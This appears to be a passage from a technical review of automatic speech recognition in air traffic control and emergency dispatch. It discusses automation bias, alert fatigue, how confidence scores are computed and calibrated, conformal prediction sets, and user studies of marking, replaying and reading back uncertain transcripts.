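Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2023) report in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Radar Label Maintenance Support* that manual entry over 14 hours of simulation took 12,800 seconds without the recogniser and 405 seconds with it, a fall from about fifteen minutes an hour to half a minute. To measure spare attention, Ahrenhold and colleagues gave controllers an optional side task, naming the colour in which a word was printed. In heavy traffic, controllers solved an average of 34.2 of these puzzles with the recogniser and 19.9 without it. Their workload ratings changed much less, falling by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

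Spare attention should help a controller notice errors, but controllers' trust in the recogniser may grow most when they have the least time to check whether it is reliable. Their trust ratings were clearly higher with the recogniser in heavy traffic, but not reliably higher in medium traffic. Ahrenhold and colleagues suggest that in heavy traffic controllers had less time to develop doubts and had to use the system as it was.

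Other trials also indicate that recognition can save work, but they provide less evidence on uncorrected errors. *Understanding Tower Controller Communication for Support in Air Traffic Control Displays* (Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues) describes three simulated tower trials with 22 controllers. The software recognised 65% to 91% of commands, and workload fell slightly from an already low level. Problems with the comparison runs in two of the trials limit the conclusions about workload.

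Controllers may also prevent some errors by speaking more clearly when they know the software is helping them. In the tower trial with Lithuanian and Austrian controllers, the live callsign recognition rate was 94.2% when the software was assisting them and 89.1% when it wasn't. The same effect appeared in Vienna, but it was tiny.

### Errors that simulation pilots left in place

Helmke, Shetty and colleagues (2024) counted corrections more directly in *Supporting Simulation Pilots by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*. Simulation pilots play the pilots in air traffic simulations, listening to the controller and entering each instruction for the simulated aircraft to follow. The study used the DIAL simulations of airspace over Germany, where unfamiliar waypoint names had caused a lot of trouble. The recogniser filled in the command, and the simulation pilot could accept, change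 or reject it. The screen also showed the words of the last five transmissions.

In the April 2024 runs, the software made 283 errors in commands that the simulation pilots needed to enter. The pilots corrected at least 206 of these errors (73%) and left at most 77 uncorrected. A correction counted only if it came within 30 seconds, or within 60 seconds if the software had suggested nothing.

Of the 77 errors, 23 were missing flight levels. Usually the recogniser had left out the level and the simulation pilot did not add it. In some cases the aircraft had already reached the level, so the omission did no harm. But a missing value seems easy to overlook, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. In a few other cases the simulation pilot entered a wrong level, such as 290 instead of 390.

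Simulation pilots also missed many waypoints because they didn't know the names. Hearing the speech live doesn't help much if the listener can't recognise the word either. The software still helped despite its errors. Helmke and colleagues say new simulation pilots were lost in half of these cases with it and in nearly all of them without it.

An on-screen notice can alert operators to some commands that the software misses. In a simulation of Frankfurt's apron, where aircraft park and taxi, the display showed a notice when the software found no command in a transmission, and the controller then had to enter the command by hand (Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues, *Apron Controller Support by Integration of Automatic Speech Recognition*). The notice might not appear if the software recognised one command in a transmission but missed another.

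The software at Frankfurt also discarded commands that didn't fit the traffic, such as telling an arriving aircraft to taxi out for take-off. This leaves fewer errors for the controller to notice, but the remaining ones fit the traffic and are therefore harder to spot, so the controller might catch a smaller share of them.

### Did people trust the software too much?

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without the checking one would otherwise do. An uncorrected error doesn't prove automation bias, because the operator may have misheard the instruction, forgotten it or been too busy to enter it.

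Helmke and colleagues doubt that too much trust caused the simulation pilots' errors. In March 2024, a wrong audio setting raised the word error rate to 21.6%, and the simulation pilots knew that most of the output was unreliable. Yet about 9% of their commands were wrong, compared with 4% in April, when the recogniser worked much better.

But the software got only about half of the commands right in March, so there were also many more errors to catch. If about 9% of commands were still wrong at the end, the simulation pilots had apparently caught roughly 80% of the errors, compared with 73% in April. They may have checked less carefully when the software was better, as automation bias would predict, but the difference is too small and the March estimate too rough to show this. Helmke and colleagues also had no runs without the recogniser, so they couldn't measure how many commands simulation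 pilots miss without it.

The Vienna trial did have such runs, and it shows that the recogniser reduced the total number of errors. But it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors controllers would have avoided if the software hadn't suggested a value. Researchers could measure this by planting wrong values in the software's output and comparing operators who see them with operators who only hear the speech, but none of these trials did so.

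### When a transcript changes what people hear

A wrong transcript can discourage checking, and forensic research shows that it can also change what people believe they hear. The phonetician Helen Fraser has studied covert police recordings, which are often so unclear that courts give juries a police transcript to help them. In an article for The Conversation, she describes an experiment in which people first listened to such a recording without a transcript. Virtually nobody heard anything like the police transcript, which was inaccurate. When she suggested its words, one third of the listeners confidently heard them. Many continued to hear them even after learning that experts on both sides agreed nobody had spoken them.

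The police transcript might still have resembled the sound in some way, so Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, used a phrase she had made up, with a recording from a real murder trial. A very high proportion of listeners heard that phrase too, an effect psychologists call priming.

Courts have a safeguard much like the assurance about human operators. According to Fraser and Loakes, the judge tells jurors to listen carefully and reach their own conclusion rather than simply accept the transcript. This assumes that people can tell when they have heard something for themselves. In *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) found that listeners' confidence is a poor guide to whether they heard correctly, and warned that lawyers and even judges can be misled.

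This research applies most directly to someone who replays an unclear emergency call with the transcript already on the screen. The recogniser has probably produced some text, because it often does so for speech that people can't make out. If the transcript includes "he has a gun", a supervisor who plays the recording to check may hear those words in the noise and sincerely confirm them. Listening before reading the transcript would be safer, although Fraser's first experiment suggests that this wouldn't protect everyone.

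The effect is probably much weaker for clear live speech. A controller who clearly hears "one one zero" has a good chance of noticing that the text shows 130, if they look at it. The controller usually hears the speech before the text appears and, unlike a juror, can ask the speaker to repeat it. When a controller clearly hears the right level but accepts a wrong one, inattention is a more likely explanation than altered hearing.

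Much safety-critical speech lies between these extremes. Static may cover one digit of a pilot's readback, or a caller may whisper an address. Priming could well affect how operators hear that digit or address, even if the rest of the message is clear. Fraser's experiments don't provide a rate for such cases, and the one-third figure comes from speech far less clear than most radio traffic.

### When operators stop believing alerts

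Operators can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct output. If most alerts are false, people learn to dismiss them, including the true ones, which is called alert fatigue. Users of the Icelandic readback checker would be at risk of this because about two thirds of its alerts on real traffic were false.

Ignoring an alert can be reasonable. Suppose that p is the share of alerts that are true, H the harm that an operator prevents by responding to a true alert, and C the cost of checking any alert. Checking is worthwhile on average if

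p × H > C

A possible cardiac arrest justifies a quick question to the caller even if only one alert in six is correct, because H is so large. But a slightly wrong speed in a readback may not justify a call on a busy frequency, even if half the alerts are correct. If both kinds of alert look and sound the same, an operator who has learned to dismiss the trivial ones may also dismiss a serious one.

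If a checker detects 80% of the dangerous errors that a controller missed, but the controller responds to half of its alerts, only 40% of those errors get corrected. Making the checker more sensitive could even reduce the number corrected if the extra false alerts made the controller respond less often.

The Copenhagen dispatchers each saw few false alerts, so alert fatigue is a possible but not especially good explanation for why they didn't act on every cardiac arrest alert. They may instead have doubted an alert because it contradicted what they had just heard. If a caller says the patient is breathing, a bare warning gives the dispatcher little reason to think otherwise. Some may have asked another question, received a reassuring answer and reasonably decided against a full response. Others may have been too busy talking to notice the screen. These explanations call for different remedies,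 and the simplest way to tell them apart would be to ask dispatchers soon after such calls.

### Which mistake to expect

Software that fills in values is more likely to encourage automation bias, because it is usually right. In Vienna, about one command in forty was misrecognized, so a controller had to check about forty entries to find one error. Few people can do that attentively for a whole shift. The risk is probably highest when the wrong value is plausible, the operator is busy and the system accepts the value unless the operator corrects it.

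Software that raises alerts about rare events is more likely to cause alert fatigue, because most of its alerts are false. It can also encourage automation bias, since a controller could dismiss its warnings and still be less vigilant when it gives none.

An uncorrected recognition error could also cause a false alert in another tool. Ahrenhold and colleagues point out that controllers have other safeguards, including software that monitors whether aircraft keep to their cleared levels. A wrong radar label doesn't by itself send the aircraft to the wrong height, because the pilot flies the level that he or she heard. But if the monitoring software takes the cleared level from that label, it could warn about an aircraft that is flying correctly.

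There is hardly any evidence on these problems from working control rooms. Ahrenhold and colleagues wrote in 2023 that air traffic control did not yet use this kind of speech recognition and understanding in operations, and all the detection rates above come from simulators. The Vienna controllers used the system for a single day, but automation bias and alert fatigue may take months to develop. That day included no bad weather or departing traffic, and no emergencies, when an unnoticed error could do the most harm.

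Seattle already uses software on live dispatch calls. Its dispatchers hear the caller, which should help them catch errors, but the published accounts omit how often dispatchers reject a prompt and how often a rejected prompt was right. Without both numbers, nobody can tell whether dispatchers are correcting the software's mistakes, accepting them or ignoring good advice.

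## Measuring how unsure the system is

An operator can't check every word on the screen, but software could highlight the words most likely to be wrong. Recognisers already compute a probability for each piece of text they write. Whether these probabilities help depends on how accurate they are and how the software combines them.

### From token probabilities to one score

A recogniser writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the probability of the token it picks is the simplest confidence score. To get one score for an utterance, developers usually average the logarithms of these probabilities and take the exponential:

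confidence = exp((1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability of token i given the audio and the tokens before it. Galbraith and colleagues use this formula in their design for Caribbean emergency services and treat a score below 0.7 as low.

Suppose an instruction has twelve tokens. Eleven have a probability of 0.99, and the twelfth, a digit of the flight level, has a probability of 0.40. The utterance scores 0.92, well above 0.7, but the digit is more likely wrong than right if the probabilities are accurate. The chance that all twelve tokens are right is the product of their probabilities, about 0.36. The utterance would score below 0.7 only if the digit's probability fell below 0.016.

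Galbraith and colleagues chose one score per utterance because they think triage requires a judgement of the transcript as a whole. Average confidence does help with that. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine recognisers on 90 English recordings. With all nine, transcripts with higher average confidence tended to have lower word error rates (WER). An average can therefore identify a call that the recogniser garbled throughout, but it can easily miss a single wrong digit, so safety-critical slots such as callsigns, levels, addresses and doses need their own scores.

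Scoring a word also requires a rule for combining the scores of its tokens. If a recogniser splits the waypoint "barmen" into "bar" at 0.98 and "men" at 0.45, the mean is 0.72, the geometric mean 0.66 and the minimum 0.45. *Beyond Encoder Fusion* (2026) uses the geometric mean so that words don't score lower just because they have more tokens. *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025) found that the minimum worked best with Whisper's raw probabilities. That makes sense for names, since one wrong token makes the whole name wrong.

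### Checking the scores against the truth

If a recogniser gives many words a score of 0.90, about nine in ten of them should be right. This agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. To measure it, researchers compare the output with human transcripts, sort the tokens or words into bins by score, and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

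Here n_b is the number of items in bin b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose one bin has 900 words with an average confidence of 0.98, of which 97% are correct, and another has 100 words with an average confidence of 0.80, of which 50% are correct. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 3.9 percentage points, even though the average confidence in the second bin is 30 points too high.

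For this reason, some researchers also report the gap in the worst bin. In *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, Jia and Van hamme (2026) found that their recogniser's raw word scores on clean audiobook recordings were off by 1.7 points on average and by 17.9 in the worst bin.

Good calibration alone doesn't help anyone find errors. A recogniser that gets 95% of words right and gives every word a score of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right words from wrong ones. In the test by Kuhn and colleagues, only 41% to 55% of the words that scored below the threshold were wrong, and flagging those words caught 36% to 64% of the errors that could be scored. Even these figures overstate how well flagging would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each transcript after comparing the transcript with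 the correct text. The best thresholds averaged 0.55 for one recogniser and 0.94 for another, so a threshold that suits one product may be useless for another.

### Noise, accent and invented text

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added speech-like noise to 400 sentences and recorded Whisper's confidence score for each token. They also trained a small program to lower scores that looked too high. In the table, a confidently wrong token is a wrong token that scored at least 0.7.

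| Speech compared with noise | ECE before and after correction (points) | Confidently wrong tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB louder | 4.1 → 3.4 | 5.0% → 3.9% |
| 0 to 5 dB louder | 3.6 → 4.6 | 5.0% → 3.9% |
| 0 to 5 dB quieter | 3.8 → 7.6 | 5.1% → 3.8% |
| 5 to 10 dB quieter | 5.7 → 5.2 | 8.1% → 5.4% |
| 10 to 15 dB quieter | 11.2 → 6.1 | 12.7% → 7.6% |
| 15 to 18 dB quieter | 24.0 → 13.5 | 22.4% → 10.2% |

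The raw confidence scores stayed fairly well calibrated until the noise was more than 5 decibels louder than the speech, although Whisper was already making many more errors by then. In the worst noise, more than a fifth of all tokens were wrong but had high confidence scores. The correction helped most there, but it made calibration worse in moderate noise, where the raw scores were already good.

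Unfamiliar recordings can make confidence scores even less reliable than noise does. When Jia and Van hamme tested their audiobook recogniser on recordings by volunteers, its WER was 45.8%, and the average calibration error of its raw word confidence scores rose from 1.7 to 23.8 points.

There is less evidence on accents, and that test included only speakers with US accents. An average can hide poor calibration for a minority of callers. If words scored 0.90 are right 92% of the time for nine tenths of callers and 72% of the time for the rest, they are right 90% of the time overall, so the scores look perfectly calibrated. An emergency centre should therefore measure calibration separately for the main groups of callers it serves and for distressed callers, since *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that confidence scores vary with the speaker's emotion and the length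 of the utterance.

Token probabilities may also fail to reveal invented text. Huo and colleagues removed obvious inventions before their analysis, partly by looking for a low average probability. This method evidently catches some inventions but might miss fluent ones. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so once a recogniser has started a common phrase, the rest may score highly even if nobody is speaking.

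### Separately trained estimators

A trained estimator takes evidence about each word and outputs a probability that the word is correct. It learns from recordings with human transcripts, which show where the recogniser made mistakes.

Jia and Van hamme's estimator for words has only about 400 parameters. It uses the scores and ranks that a recogniser produces while searching for the best sentence. Ranks matter because the best sentence overall may contain a token that ranked second at its own step. Such a token can't have a probability above 0.5, so its raw score makes it look doubtful even when it is right.

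On the audiobooks, the estimator cut the worst-bin error from 17.9 to 8.2 points, but it separated right words from wrong ones slightly less well than the raw scores did. On the volunteers' recordings, it cut the average error only from 23.8 to 18.6 points. After the researchers retrained it on 20,000 of those recordings, the error fell to 2.3 points. An air traffic service or dispatch centre would probably need its own transcribed recordings to retrain the estimator.

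Aggarwal and colleagues instead turned a copy of Whisper into an estimator that receives the audio and the finished transcript. Their test recordings included dinner parties. A randomly chosen correct word scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time with raw probabilities and 90% of the time with the large version of the estimator. The estimator also beat the built-in scores of a commercial recogniser it hadn't been trained on. However, it is about as large as the recogniser itself and adds delay.

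Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi set a stricter test in *Ask, Don't Guess* (October 2026). They used conversations recorded with both distant and close microphones, and counted a token as an error if the recogniser produced something different from the close recording. They required at least 70% of the flagged tokens to be real errors. Entropy, a simple measure of how widely the recogniser spreads its probabilities, detected only 4% of the errors in one set of meetings and 18.5% at a set of dinner parties. Their trained estimator detected far more, 32.5% and 49.4%, but still missed more than half of the errors in each set.

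Most confidence scores also ignore missing words (deletions), because a word that isn't in the transcript has no token to score. If a recogniser drops "not", the remaining words can all score highly. Kuhn and colleagues left deletions out of their results, as did Jia and Van hamme. The estimator in *Ask, Don't Guess* partly addresses the problem by also predicting how many words are missing before each token.

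### Alternative transcripts and repeated sampling

Many recognisers use beam search, which builds several candidate transcripts at once. A list of the best few shows which words the system is unsure of, such as a single digit of a flight level. The list is less useful if its entries differ only in words like "a" and "the", and it can't help if the correct flight level isn't on it.

Parashar and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash five alternative transcripts of each utterance and prompted it to produce a corrected one. This removed 6% of the word errors in the meetings and 5% at the dinner parties. Always picking the best of the five would have removed 28% and 27%, respectively. The lists therefore contained far more useful information than the model used, probably because it could compare the alternatives only by how well they read.

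Language models do better after training on such lists, according to earlier studies reviewed by Kudryavtsev and colleagues. Prompting an untrained corrector with a single transcript mostly makes the text worse.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) compares two ways for a language model to use a recogniser's five alternative transcripts of speech in West Frisian, a minority language in the Netherlands. The model either writes its own correction, which may include words found in none of the five, or can only pick one of them by number. Picking seems safer for callsigns and drug names, because the model can't introduce a name that the recogniser never proposed.

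Developers can also run the recogniser several times with some randomness and see how often the text changes. This works only if the errors vary between runs. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (Bao, 2026) tested this on synthetic questions in a Nigerian accent, running Whisper five times on each. One film title, "Hanuman Patal Vijay", became "Honourable Peter Vijay". Giving all the versions to four question-answering systems recovered at most 2.5% of the accuracy lost to recognition errors, and three of the systems did slightly worse.

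Bao concludes that the same names went wrong in run after run. He measured the quality of the answers but didn't test whether agreement between runs could serve as a confidence score. Still, his result suggests that a recogniser can make the same mistake five times, and an operator might take the repetition for certainty.

### Disagreement between recognisers

A second recogniser offers a more independent check. Software aligns the two transcripts word by word and marks where they differ. With three or more recognisers, it can take a vote, a method known as ROVER. *MOVER* (2025) explains that the method relies on the recognisers making different errors. *Sommelier* (2026) accepts a word if two of three recognisers produce it, partly to remove false text that recognisers produce during silence or noise.

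*Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that requiring two transcripts to agree can make the accepted ones more reliable, but excludes most utterances. Standard Whisper made an error in 53% of the utterances it transcribed from dialogues with Dutch children. The researchers asked GPT-5 to reject transcripts that looked odd, but 38% of those it accepted were still wrong. With a version of Whisper trained on children's speech, 11% of the transcripts GPT-5 accepted were wrong. The error rate fell to 2.6% when the researchers accepted only utterances that both versions had transcribed identically and GPT-5 had approved. But only 40% of the utterances passed, and 21% in a similar English test. A control room can't ignore the rest, so it would have to use disagreement between transcripts to decide what to check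 first.

Agreement is less reassuring when recognisers share weaknesses. Suppose two recognisers each get a digit wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time, but if the same static causes both to fail, this could be as high as 5%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also argues that agreement between AI models in general doesn't imply correctness. A buyer should prefer recognisers with different designs and training data, and should use the list of callsigns on radar to guide only one of them.

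Voting can also hide disagreements between recognisers. *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM* (2025) describes a method that marks the places where two recognisers differ and uses a third to settle them. If that fails, the method keeps the first recogniser's words. This is reasonable when preparing training data, but an operator in a control room most needs to see the words that remain unsettled.

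A fixed rule for breaking ties has risks too. In *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026), a vote between the two strongest recognisers still let through invented text on a few of 500 clips, because one recogniser wrote words where the other had correctly written nothing. The developers responded by outputting nothing whenever the strongest recogniser detected silence. On an emergency line, the same rule could delete whispered words that only the weaker recogniser had picked up.

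### Sets of answers with a stated coverage rate

Conformal prediction turns a system's scores into a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes the procedure, which could be applied to flight levels.

1. Collect 999 recorded instructions with known levels. For each one, subtract the probability that the recogniser gave the correct level from 1, so that a high result means a poor fit.
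2. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the 950th. Suppose it is 0.88.
3. For a new instruction, include every level that has a result of 0.88 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.12.

If the recogniser gives 110 a probability of 0.50, 130 a probability of 0.42 and every other level less than 0.12, the set is {110, 130}. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets several answers as doubt, a single answer as confidence, and an empty set as a sign that the input is too unusual to classify.

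The procedure works even if the recogniser's probabilities are badly calibrated, though the sets may then be large. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that smaller sets are more useful at the same coverage. A set of nine flight levels may well include the right one, but the controller would still have to ask the pilot which one it is.

The main condition is that new recordings resemble those used for calibration. New radios or a different sector could violate this condition without any visible sign. The 95% coverage is also an average, so it may be much lower for some speakers.

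*CoVeR* (2025) describes a method that builds prediction sets step by step, but its guarantee weakens as the sequence gets longer. The guarantee shrinks to (1 − α)^L, where α is the permitted error rate per step and L is the number of steps. At 95% per step, the guarantee for twelve tokens is only 54%, so it makes more sense to build one set for a whole slot.

*Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (2023) builds sets from the alternatives that beam search produces, but these sets cannot include an answer that the search has already dropped. *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025) applies conformal prediction to labeling emotions in speech. A trial on callsigns or addresses would be more informative for the uses discussed here.

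### Carrying doubt from one program to the next

As the opening section described, a plain cascade drops all of this information at the hand-overs between its programs.

One remedy is to mark the uncertain parts of a transcript. In *RAS*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of Whisper to write a placeholder where it would otherwise guess, as in "descend flight level one [unclear] zero". They scored transcripts by subtracting a penalty for errors from the share of correct words. The penalty for a placeholder was about half that for a wrong word, a ratio they estimated from the preferences of 42 listeners.

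Replacing low-probability words with placeholders raised the score on clean audiobooks from 0.860 to 0.865, while training raised it to 0.881. When the noise was as loud as the speech, training raised the score by 0.27. Some of the benefit of training may come from better recognition, since it also made the transcripts more accurate in another test.

A placeholder prevents a guess from being treated as fact, but it also discards the candidates, so the next program has no data showing that a missing digit was probably a one or a three. A fuller record would include each slot's value, probability, alternatives and position in the recording.

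The software can work out a slot's probability by adding up the transcripts that mean the same thing. If "one one zero" has a probability of 0.50, "one ten" 0.30 and "one three zero" 0.20, then level 110 has 0.80. This assumes that the program extracting the level makes no mistakes of its own. If the slots are independent, the probability of the whole instruction is the product:

P(instruction) = P(intent) × P(callsign) × P(level)

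Confidence scores of 0.99 for the intent, 0.95 for the callsign and 0.80 for the level multiply to 0.75, so about one such instruction in four would contain an error.

Slot errors tend to cluster, as word errors do, so the probability that every slot is correct is usually higher than the product of the slot probabilities. However the errors are related, that probability can't exceed the lowest slot probability or fall below 1 minus the sum of the slots' error probabilities. In this example the range is 0.74 to 0.80, so assuming independence makes little difference. With five slots at 0.80 each, the product is 0.33, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.80.

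Assuming that errors are independent is more dangerous when the software treats a matching readback as extra evidence. If the same recogniser misheard both speakers, or was biased towards the controller's words when it transcribed the pilot, the match adds little evidence. Calibration errors also compound when slot scores are multiplied. Five slots scored at 0.98 give a 90% chance that the whole instruction is correct, but if each slot is actually right 95% of the time, the chance is 77%.

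There is little evidence that language models use such numbers well. In Galbraith and colleagues' untested design, a low score triggers a prompt for the model to mark uncertain details and note similar-sounding alternatives. In the Korean experiment described earlier, a general warning about recognition errors didn't help. It seems safer to have an ordinary program carry the probabilities alongside the language model's text, so the model can't drop or alter them.

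### Asking the language model how sure it is

A language model's stated confidence can't reflect audio quality if the model receives only the transcript. For example, a clear recording and one full of static might both produce the transcript "descend flight level one one zero". The model gets the same input both times, so it has no basis for giving them different scores.

Suppose that 80% of such transcripts come from clear audio and are right 98% of the time, while the rest come from static and are right 58% of the time. The best the model could do is give them all a score of 0.90. That is well calibrated on average, but too low for the clear recordings and far too high for the others. A better language model can't fix this, because the text doesn't show which recordings were clear.

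The model can still catch some transcripts that read oddly, as GPT-5 did with the Dutch children's speech. A speech language model that receives the audio could in principle do better, but its stated confidence would need the same calibration tests as any other score.

Asking speakers to repeat doubtful passages can resolve uncertainty that text alone can't. Parashar and colleagues simulated this by using the close-microphone recordings as the replies. In the meetings, this removed 16% of the word errors, compared with 6% when Gemini worked from five alternatives. It required about five interruptions a minute, which would be intolerable on a busy frequency, so a practical system would have to ask only about the slots that matter most.

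## Showing the uncertainty to the operator

A confidence score helps an operator only if the operator can act on it in time. The simplest design marks doubtful words and lets the operator decide what to do about them. Other designs offer alternatives, replay the audio, leave a gap, ask the speaker to repeat the message, read the result back or pass the call to a person. Researchers have tested some of these designs on users, but none of the experiments below involved controllers or dispatchers.

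### Marking doubtful words

In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, Vertanen and Kristensson (2008) had 16 people read out paragraphs of about 20 words and then look for the recogniser's errors. For half of the paragraphs, the software underlined doubtful words in red and showed a gap where a word might be missing. Clicking on an error corrected it at once, so the times below cover only the search. The researchers asked participants to be fast and accurate but set no deadline.

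| | No underlining | Underlining |
|---|---|---|
| All errors found | 81% | 84% |
| Low-confidence errors found (visibly underlined in the second column) | 81% | 92% |
| High-confidence errors found (not visibly underlined) | 82% | 71% |
| Time per paragraph | 9.0 seconds | 9.7 seconds |

Only the improvement for low-confidence errors was statistically significant. The drop for high-confidence errors could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if people stopped checking unmarked words.

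If the gain and the loss are both really 11 points, marking helps only when it covers more than half of the errors. The totals suggest that it covered about 60% in this experiment, which would explain why the overall benefit was so small. Marking could do more harm than good with some of the recognisers compared in the previous section, which missed more than half of their errors even at the best thresholds.

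Kuhn and colleagues also tested marking under time pressure. They had 36 German speakers correct three-minute transcripts while the recording played, with no chance to replay it. Participants reduced the word error rate (WER) by 47% without marks, by 48% when the software marked about 4% of the words, and by 45% when it marked 13% to 21%. The differences were not significant.

The lighter marking directed people's attention, since they were clearly more likely to change marked words than unmarked ones. With the heavier marking, this difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Of the sixteen participants who commented on the marks, ten found them irritating and seven said they had begun to ignore them.

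Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, showed 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing people videos of simulated business meetings, with captions that had a WER of 23.2%. Although these viewers couldn't easily check the text against the sound, 86.4% ranked captions without uncertainty marks first among four styles. They had to keep up with the conversation, and many found the marks distracting. They also judged marked captions to be less accurate, even though the error rates were the same. The study measured preferences, so it doesn't show whether marks helped people understand the meeting.

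The threshold may have contributed to the distraction by marking too many words. Berke and colleagues treated any word with a confidence score below 0.995 as uncertain, according to *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025). In Kuhn and colleagues' study, a threshold of 0.99 marked up to a fifth of the words.

In Pucci's doctoral thesis, *Multi-modality For All*, 16 students watched an English lecture with one of four caption formats. Students seemed to understand the lecture best with one of the colour-coded formats, but the groups were too small to establish this.

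These results are a reason for control rooms to mark uncertainty only in the details that matter, such as a flight level or house number. An operator could then act on each mark instead of learning to ignore it.

### Alternatives, replay and gaps

A short list such as "15 or 50" shows the operator what else the speaker might have said, which a mark alone does not. The operator may recognise the right answer at once.

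However, the way the software presents the alternatives can influence which one the operator chooses. Hernandez, Luna and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Pictograms for Repairing Multilingual ASR Errors*, plan to test an interface that shows alternative words, replays the doubtful stretch of audio and sometimes adds a picture. They give the example of the French words "sans" (without), "sang" (blood) and "cent" (hundred), which sound the same. Only "sang" is easy to draw, and a picture beside it might lead people to choose it even when the speaker meant another word. A dispatch screen could have the same effect if it showed a map pin for only one of two possible addresses.

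Hernandez and colleagues haven't run their experiment yet, but their scoring plan would suit other designs too. They will count how often people correct a wrong word, leave it wrong, or replace a correct word with a wrong one. A test that counted only corrections would miss the errors people introduce themselves.

Replay lets the operator judge the sound itself, but it is slow for a whole call and quick only for something short, such as a single number. In *Two experiments comparing reading with listening*, people worked 1.2 times as fast with transcripts as with audio when they had to read carefully, and 2.9 times as fast when scanning for information. Vemuri, DeCamp and colleagues found that people understood recordings faster and more accurately with both sped-up audio and an imperfect transcript. According to Vertanen and Kristensson, showing the recogniser's confidence in that transcript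 made no difference to comprehension.

A replay is a poor check if the operator has already read the recogniser's guess. Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011), in *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, used a disputed utterance from a real case and concluded that a judge's caution alone was unlikely to overcome the effect of a suggested wording. A label such as "may be inaccurate" probably wouldn't overcome it either. When a number is very doubtful, the software could hide its guess until the operator has listened to the recording. The operator may also miss what the caller is saying live while listening to a replay.

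A gap in the transcript avoids suggesting an answer to the operator. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a recogniser for lectures and interviews, recommends leaving some hard-to-hear phrases untranscribed, partly because wrong text can disrupt a language model's summary. In dispatch, a blank house number can't send a crew to the wrong house, and it gives the call-taker a reason to ask. The field should be marked "unclear" so that nobody thinks the caller gave no number.

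### Reading the result back to the speaker

Asking the speaker again can settle doubts that a display cannot, because speakers know what they meant. Software can also read its transcript aloud for the speaker to check. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2024) tested this with 48 people online. Working without a deadline, each person recorded 40 phrases of five to ten words, heard the recogniser's version of each once, and said whether it was right.

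| Playback | Judged correctly | Time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slow | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only when confidence was low | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Beep first when confidence was low | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Slowing down only for doubtful phrases was significantly more accurate than always speaking slowly. Its advantage over normal speed could be due to chance.

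Participants often knew that something was wrong without knowing what. Across all four conditions, they located only 49% of the individual errors. They found 62% of missing words but just 2% of added words. They were checking sentences they had just read aloud, probably in quiet rooms, so a frightened caller would probably do worse.

Playback can also repeat the original confusion. If the recogniser transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty", the caller may hear the software's "fifty" as "fifteen" and accept it. Reading the digits separately, as "five zero", would make the mistake easier to hear.

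### One address from doubtful audio to confirmed entry

Suppose a caller says "fifteen Mill Lane" beside a busy road. The recogniser gives 50 a probability of 0.55 and 15 a probability of 0.40, so a plain cascade enters 50 without showing the operator the uncertainty. The next table compares the alternatives.

Most of the times are rough estimates that assume a two-second recording and a caller who answers immediately. The machine readback time comes from Nowrin and Vertanen's experiment. The transfer time comes from TRIDENT, the Caribbean dispatch design by Galbraith and colleagues, where processing a call takes at least 12 seconds before it goes to the top of the queue.

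| Design | What happens | Added time | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked word | The screen underlines 50 | 1 second to notice, more to resolve | The call-taker ignores the mark |
| Alternatives | The call-taker chooses 50 or 15 | 2 seconds | The call-taker remembers wrongly |
| Replay | The call-taker listens again | 4 seconds | Traffic noise hides the number again |
| Gap | The call-taker sees "unclear" and asks | 5 seconds | The call-taker mishears the answer |
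| Request to repeat | The software prompts the call-taker to ask | 5 seconds | The call-taker mishears the answer |
| Machine readback | The software reads the address to the caller | About 5 seconds, plus processing | The caller accepts "fifty" |
| Transfer | A call handled by software goes to a person | At least 12 seconds, plus any wait | Nobody is free |

Processing took about four seconds in Nowrin and Vertanen's experiment, though they expect a faster design to reduce this. If the caller rejects the address, correcting it takes longer still.

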